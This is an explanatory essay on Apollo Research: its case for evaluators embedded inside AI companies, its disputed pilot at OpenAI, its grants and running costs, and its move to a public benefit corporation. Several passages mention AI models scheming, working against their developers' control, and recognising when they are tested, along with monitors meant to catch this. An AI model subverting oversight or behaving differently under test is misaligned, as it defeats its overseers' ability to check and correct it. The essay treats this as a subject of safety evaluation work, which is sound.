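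By September, Apollo was arguing for evaluators who work inside AI companies with access like an employee's. In *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), Apollo Research gave three limits of testing only the finished model: a dangerous model may do harm inside the company before its release, much depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures, and the model may recognize the tests. It added that such testing could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo had an interest in this conclusion because it hoped to do the work itself, but its reasons are good, and others had made the same case before.

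### The OpenAI pilot

The demand for embedded evaluators is Apollo's burden-of-proof theory in its most developed form. In *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), Apollo Research set out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence before it continues. Here "subversion" means a model working against its developers' means of aligning or controlling it or its successors:

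1. Training did not reward subversion.
2. Strong evaluations found no tendency toward it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Monitors would have detected the reasoning behind it.

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced that it would let four groups examine versions of these questions and related ones from inside the company. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists the groups as Apollo, METR, Transluce and the interpretability company Goodfire. In *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), Apollo said that six of its people would work within OpenAI for four months on all four claims.

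The terms give Apollo some independence. It plans to publish two reports. OpenAI can ask it to remove confidential information, but not merely because a finding is unfavorable, and Apollo may explain how any cuts affect its conclusions. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way, but it can say when OpenAI has refused to confirm something.

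Critics compared this with Altman's promise in September of "employee-like access". Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the evaluators could read OpenAI's internal messages. Apollo's team could talk freely only to employees OpenAI had approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such work and that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) thought people should be glad that the pilot was happening at all and had credible partners, but should also say plainly that it fell short of the promise.

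The disagreement sharpened within three weeks. Meinke, the first author of the 2024 study and now Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI was treating the assignment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). OpenAI's head of research, Mark Chen, called this a "mischaracterization" of the initial access OpenAI had intended to give (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Nightingale sided with Apollo and judged the access too narrow to assess the four claims.

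If Meinke is right, OpenAI has accepted that outsiders may ask for proof but does not yet let them see enough to judge it. Apollo had warned of a similar problem in *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), writing that embedded evaluations might achieve little if evaluators lacked access or if their findings had little influence on decisions. As of December 5, the two organizations were still negotiating.

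## Who funded Apollo and whether it needed donations

When Mowshowitz wrote that Apollo would "need serious funding", it had been raising money for about a year and a half. The grants with published amounts total roughly $5.2 million. About 72% of that came from the foundation Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025.

### The published grants

Apollo started with the research charity Rethink Priorities as its fiscal sponsor. A fiscal sponsor receives and manages money for a project that lacks its own charitable status, so donors could support Apollo before it set up a charity.

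Open Philanthropy made the first large grant, $1,535,480 for startup costs (*Apollo Research — Startup Funding*, 2023). In May 2024 it added $2,178,700 for general support.

Jaan Tallinn was the next largest source. For the second half of 2023, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (2023) listed three sums from him for Apollo: $490,000 through SFF, $115,331 through a related body called Survival and Flourishing .Com, and $277,169 through Lightspeed Grants, a separate process that ran at the same time. These total $882,500, or $643,000 without Lightspeed's first payment of $239,500.

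It is also easy to count the same money twice. The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) had already paid the $490,000 as a "speculation grant", an advance that it deducts from its final recommendation. Apollo mentioned about $500,000 in speculation grants when it answered donors' questions on Manifund's *Apollo Research* page, and this is almost certainly the same money. SFF recommended another $251,000 in 2024, including a $10,000 advance.

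Manifund, a website where people fund projects directly, records eight donations to Apollo. The two largest total $300,000. The latest, for $10,000, was made around the turn of 2025, soon after Mowshowitz's guide came out, though there is no evidence that the guide prompted it.

Apollo also received money from the AI Safety Fund, which Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and several philanthropists support. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Apollo as one of eleven groups sharing more than $5 million, but gives no individual amounts. Apollo's project was to build monitors that detect scheming from an AI agent's visible behavior.

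| Date | Source | Amount |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | Open Philanthropy | $1,535,480 |
| Second half of 2023 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund and related channels | $882,500 |
| 2023 to about early 2025 | Donors on Manifund | $339,409 |
| May 2024 | Open Philanthropy | $2,178,700 |
| Second half of 2024 | Jaan Tallinn, through the Survival and Flourishing Fund | $251,000 |
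| **Total with published amounts** | | **$5,187,089** |
| 2025 | AI Safety Fund | A share of more than $5 million |

The total leaves out a grant from the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that supports research on catastrophic risks. The charity's 2024 tax data on Siviq lists the recipient as Rethink Priorities, in its role as "fiscal Sponsor of Apollo Research". The charity classed its payments in that data as sub-grants, so the money may have come from a funder already in the table. The total also leaves out commercial contracts and a few other donors. Apollo said in 2023 that those donors had given less than $200,000 combined.

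### What Apollo cost to run

A sponsored project doesn't usually file its own accounts, so the best guide to Apollo's costs is what it told donors. In 2023 it said each employee cost about $200,000 a year, covering salary, computing, pensions, insurance, travel, visas and office space. Multiplying that figure by the number of staff gives a rough estimate of its annual spending.

| Date | Full-time staff | Estimated annual cost |
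|---|---|---|
| Autumn 2023 | 7 | $1.4 million |
| May 2024 | 15 | $3 million |
| December 2024 | up to 20 | up to $4 million |

The last row assumes that nobody left while Apollo hired five more people. The estimates may be low. In 2023, Apollo told Manifund donors that it had enough money to run for about a year with its existing team of seven. It had raised at most $2.2 million by then, or around $300,000 per person, although some of the money may have been a reserve.

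Mowshowitz's funding scale has two thresholds, $250,000 and $2 million. At $200,000 per person per year, these amounts would pay for one and a quarter staff-years and ten staff-years. At $300,000, they would pay for less than one and just under seven. A "High" need therefore meant that Apollo could use at least another half-year of its budget at the end of 2024.

Apollo had hoped to grow much faster. In its 2023 launch post, it estimated that it was $1.4 million short for its first year and could make good use of another $7–10 million. On Manifund, it said it could productively spend $5–7 million in the first year and $10–20 million in the second, noting that Redwood Research, another AI safety group, had started with $10 million.

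These figures don't fit together very well. At $200,000 each, $5–7 million would employ 25 to 35 people for a full year, but Apollo expected to have only 15 to 30 by the following June. It must have been planning for higher pay, since its salaries were a half to a tenth of those at the leading AI companies and it wanted to raise them. It reached 15 people by May 2024, the bottom of its range, probably after spending about $2 million. In its second year, its spending was perhaps a third of the lowest figure it had given. The larger numbers are better read as Apollo's ambitions than as the cost of keeping it going.

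### How urgent the need was

About two weeks after the guide appeared, Apollo Research's *18-month update* (2024) gave donors much better information about its finances. Apollo's runway, the time it could operate on the money it held, had averaged nine months since May. Its policy was to keep at least six months. With 20 staff, nine months' spending would be about $3 million, or $1 million more than the six-month minimum.

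Apollo was also earning money from contracts with governments and AI companies, but it did not publish the amount. If it had spent about $4 million since its launch and still held about $3 million, it must have taken in around $7 million, nearly $2 million more than the published grants. Contracts and unlisted gifts probably each account for some of the difference.

Apollo was not about to close, but it lacked a funder who would commit a million dollars or more every year. Its annual costs were near $4 million, so it had to raise about $1 million every three months to stay the same size. Even the second Open Philanthropy grant would have covered only six or seven months. Its leaders spent a lot of time on fundraising that they would otherwise have spent on research and management.

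In its first-year report, Apollo Research said that it had also lost some candidates to jobs in industry because the shortage kept it from making firm offers quickly enough or paying what they expected. This problem seems to have eased by December, since all five of its latest recruits had been its first choices.

Mowshowitz was therefore right that Apollo needed serious funding, if "the job in front of them" meant a larger and steadier program. But few of his readers could meet that need. A $500 donation would have paid for about half a working day of one employee's time, and Apollo would still have had to seek more funding after even a $250,000 gift.

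### The comparison with METR

Mowshowitz hoped that legibility would help Apollo as it had helped METR, which had just received major funding and, by his account, needed no more.

METR took in $13.6 million in 2024, almost all in contributions, and spent $8.2 million, according to the tax figures in ProPublica's *Model Evaluation And Threat Research*. Its income that year was more than two and a half times the total of Apollo's published grants. Some of that income may have been money carried over from the Alignment Research Center, where METR began, because METR's net assets at the end of the year exactly match its surplus for the year.

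Yet METR ended 2024 with net assets of $5.4 million, or about eight months of spending at that year's rate. Apollo's runway was slightly longer, but Apollo had a "High" funding need while METR had no funding gap. The difference was that METR had shown it could raise a very large sum for a budget twice the size of Apollo's.

METR also had a head start, since SFF recommended $3,247,000 for its predecessor about a month before Apollo launched (Austin 2023, *Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2023 H1 recs*). By 2024 SFF's support for the two groups was similar, at $251,000 for Apollo and $204,000 for METR, so METR's major funding came from elsewhere.

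METR's success shows that donors will pay for this kind of work, which supports Mowshowitz's hope, but they may not fund every group that does it. Apollo still had no recurring seven-figure commitment, even though its work was at least as easy to explain to a stranger as METR's and its insider-trading demonstration had reached newspapers and regulators.

METR may not have stayed well funded for long, either. Benjamin Todd, also a recommender in the 2024 SFF round, thought METR was funded for the short term but its computing costs were growing very rapidly. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $548,000 for METR, of which $428,000 depended on METR finding matching donations. Apollo does not appear on that list, though it may not have applied.

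### Whether a gift would have added anything

Suppose a foundation decides that Apollo should have $4 million next year and plans to cover whatever other people don't. If someone gives Apollo $100,000, the foundation gives $100,000 less and spends it on another group. Apollo still has $4 million, and the donor has in effect funded the next group on the foundation's list, which the donor may care about much less.

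Large funders do adjust in this way. In 2023, SFF waited for Lightspeed to settle its grants, then took them into account to avoid giving too much to groups that had applied to both. Open Philanthropy provided a large enough share of Apollo's funding that a similar adjustment could have cancelled out most small gifts.

But Apollo wrote in 2023 that several funders had assumed someone else had already filled its entire funding gap, or had given less because they expected others to give more. When funders all hold back like this, a donation doesn't replace money that others would have given. Apollo was asking for money at the time, so it had a reason to stress this, but funders who all think a new group looks promising could plausibly behave this way.

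Mowshowitz advises donors not to ask only what one more dollar will do. Of two groups with the same income, one might fund its best project first and ask donors to fund its fourth best, while the other spends its money on lesser projects and says its best one will close without help. A donor who looks only at the next dollar will choose the second group, and other groups will learn to copy it. By this reasoning, it would be wrong to pass over Apollo for prudently keeping at least six months of money in reserve.

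The advice does less to address the worry that donations would replace other funding. A donor who wants to reward Apollo for good work succeeds only if Apollo ends up with more money. If a foundation cuts its own grant by the amount donated, Apollo gains nothing and the donation in effect benefits someone else.

Even then, the gift might do some good. Todd pointed out that AI safety groups often get 80% of their money from one donor, and argued that spreading the sources is valuable in itself. A group with several funders can survive one of them changing its mind. About 72% of Apollo's funding came from Open Philanthropy, close to the pattern Todd described, although counting income from contracts would lower that share.

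Apollo's remaining funding gap may also be a reason for caution. If the best legible opportunities are probably funded already, as Mowshowitz warned, those that remain may be worse. He made an exception for donors who know that others haven't heard of an opportunity. That exception doesn't apply to Apollo, because Open Philanthropy and SFF had both examined it and funded it more than once.

The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *Further Funding Opportunities Based on the SFF-2024 S-Process Round* (2024) provides some direct evidence on whether Apollo needed donations. SFF used its recommenders' ratings to simulate what they would do with more money. With an extra $5 million, they would apparently have given Apollo nothing more, though they would have given Palisade Research $250,000. With an extra $10 million, they would have given Apollo $110,000 and METR $120,000.

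Todd cautioned that this list was not very reliable, because the recommenders had put less effort into judging grants at that level. He also didn't include Apollo among the funding gaps that stood out to him. This suggests that people who had compared the applications in 2024 saw more pressing uses for the next few million dollars, not that Apollo was a bad choice. A small donor with no special knowledge of Apollo had little reason to overrule them. A donor able to promise $1 million a year had more reason to, because Apollo had failed to find that kind of commitment.

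### The change to a public benefit corporation

The larger sums eventually came from investors. On January 20, 2026, Apollo Research (2026) announced that it was leaving its fiscal sponsor, Rethink Priorities, and becoming a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter also commits it to a stated public purpose. It had first expected to leave within a year of its launch, and later expected to leave in early 2025.

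Apollo gave growing demand as its main reason. It thought AI safety would become a large market and that a non-profit would struggle to serve it. It had raised a seed round (a young company's first substantial investment) led by 50Y. Other investors included Juniper Ventures, Macroscopic Ventures and the entrepreneur Bryan Johnson. Apollo did not publish the amount, but said investors had offered more than it accepted. The money was meant to pay for a separate product team, which would start with tools for monitoring AI agents that write code.

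In a sense this supports what Mowshowitz wrote about legibility, since Apollo's work was easy enough to understand that people with a lot of money backed it. But they were buying shares, not making the donations his guide was about.

Apollo had raised the possibility of such a change from the start. In 2023 it said its choice would depend on whether there was enough philanthropic money and whether it could find a product that both sold and improved safety. An early payment of $115,331 also hints that a company was involved, because it came through Survival and Flourishing .Com. Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2023-H2 Grant Round Application Announcement* (2023) said that Tallinn's grants to for-profit applicants would mostly or entirely go through that channel.

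In its launch post, Apollo also warned that trying to maximize profits from auditing or similar services "introduces obvious perverse incentives", and said that ideally philanthropic or public money would pay for everything. An evaluator that depends on AI companies for business has a reason to go easy on them. A company that sells protection against misbehaving AI has a reason to make the danger sound worse. Investors strengthen both incentives because they expect the business to grow.

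Charitable status had not removed the first of these, because Apollo was already selling services to AI companies, and some of those companies helped pay for the AI Safety Fund. Apollo publicly criticized OpenAI over access in late 2026, which is an encouraging sign that the new structure hasn't made it timid, although one dispute is weak evidence.

Apollo's main safeguard is its "mission seats" on the board of directors, held by people who must be independent of the company and its funders and who may put the mission ahead of other considerations. In January 2026, the board had three seats, including one mission seat. It will gain a second mission seat if it grows to six seats. If each director has one vote, mission directors will hold at most a third of the votes. Apollo described no veto, but said it was still working on further protections.

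The first mission director is Daniel Kokotajlo. According to Mowshowitz, when Kokotajlo left OpenAI he gave up what looked to be most of his net worth so that he could speak freely about the company. This makes him a credible choice for a job that may involve resisting financial pressure. He had also been advising Apollo since April 2024, so he knows the organization well.

For past donors, the main issue is what happened to the assets their money paid for. The new company bought the non-profit's intellectual property at the value set by an outside firm that Apollo hired. This is much better than giving the assets away, but Apollo published neither the price nor the valuation, so donors can't judge whether the price was fair. An investor who joined in 2026 will share in any profits, but someone who donated in 2023 will not, even if the donation paid for research the company now uses. The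 papers Apollo published with that money are still free to read.

As of January 2026, Apollo had not decided the future of the non-profit. It intended to spend the remaining funds on the non-profit's mission, such as building the field of evaluations or studying scheming. Philanthropy would also continue to fund part of the company's governance work and some of its research.

A gift to Apollo can still pay for something useful, but the 2024 case for giving no longer fully applies. Mowshowitz's argument for rewarding past work is weaker when part of the reward may go to shareholders. Money given for research may also free the company to spend more of its own money on products. Someone considering a large grant would want to know which legal entity will receive it, what work it will pay for, and whether investors would have paid for that work anyway.
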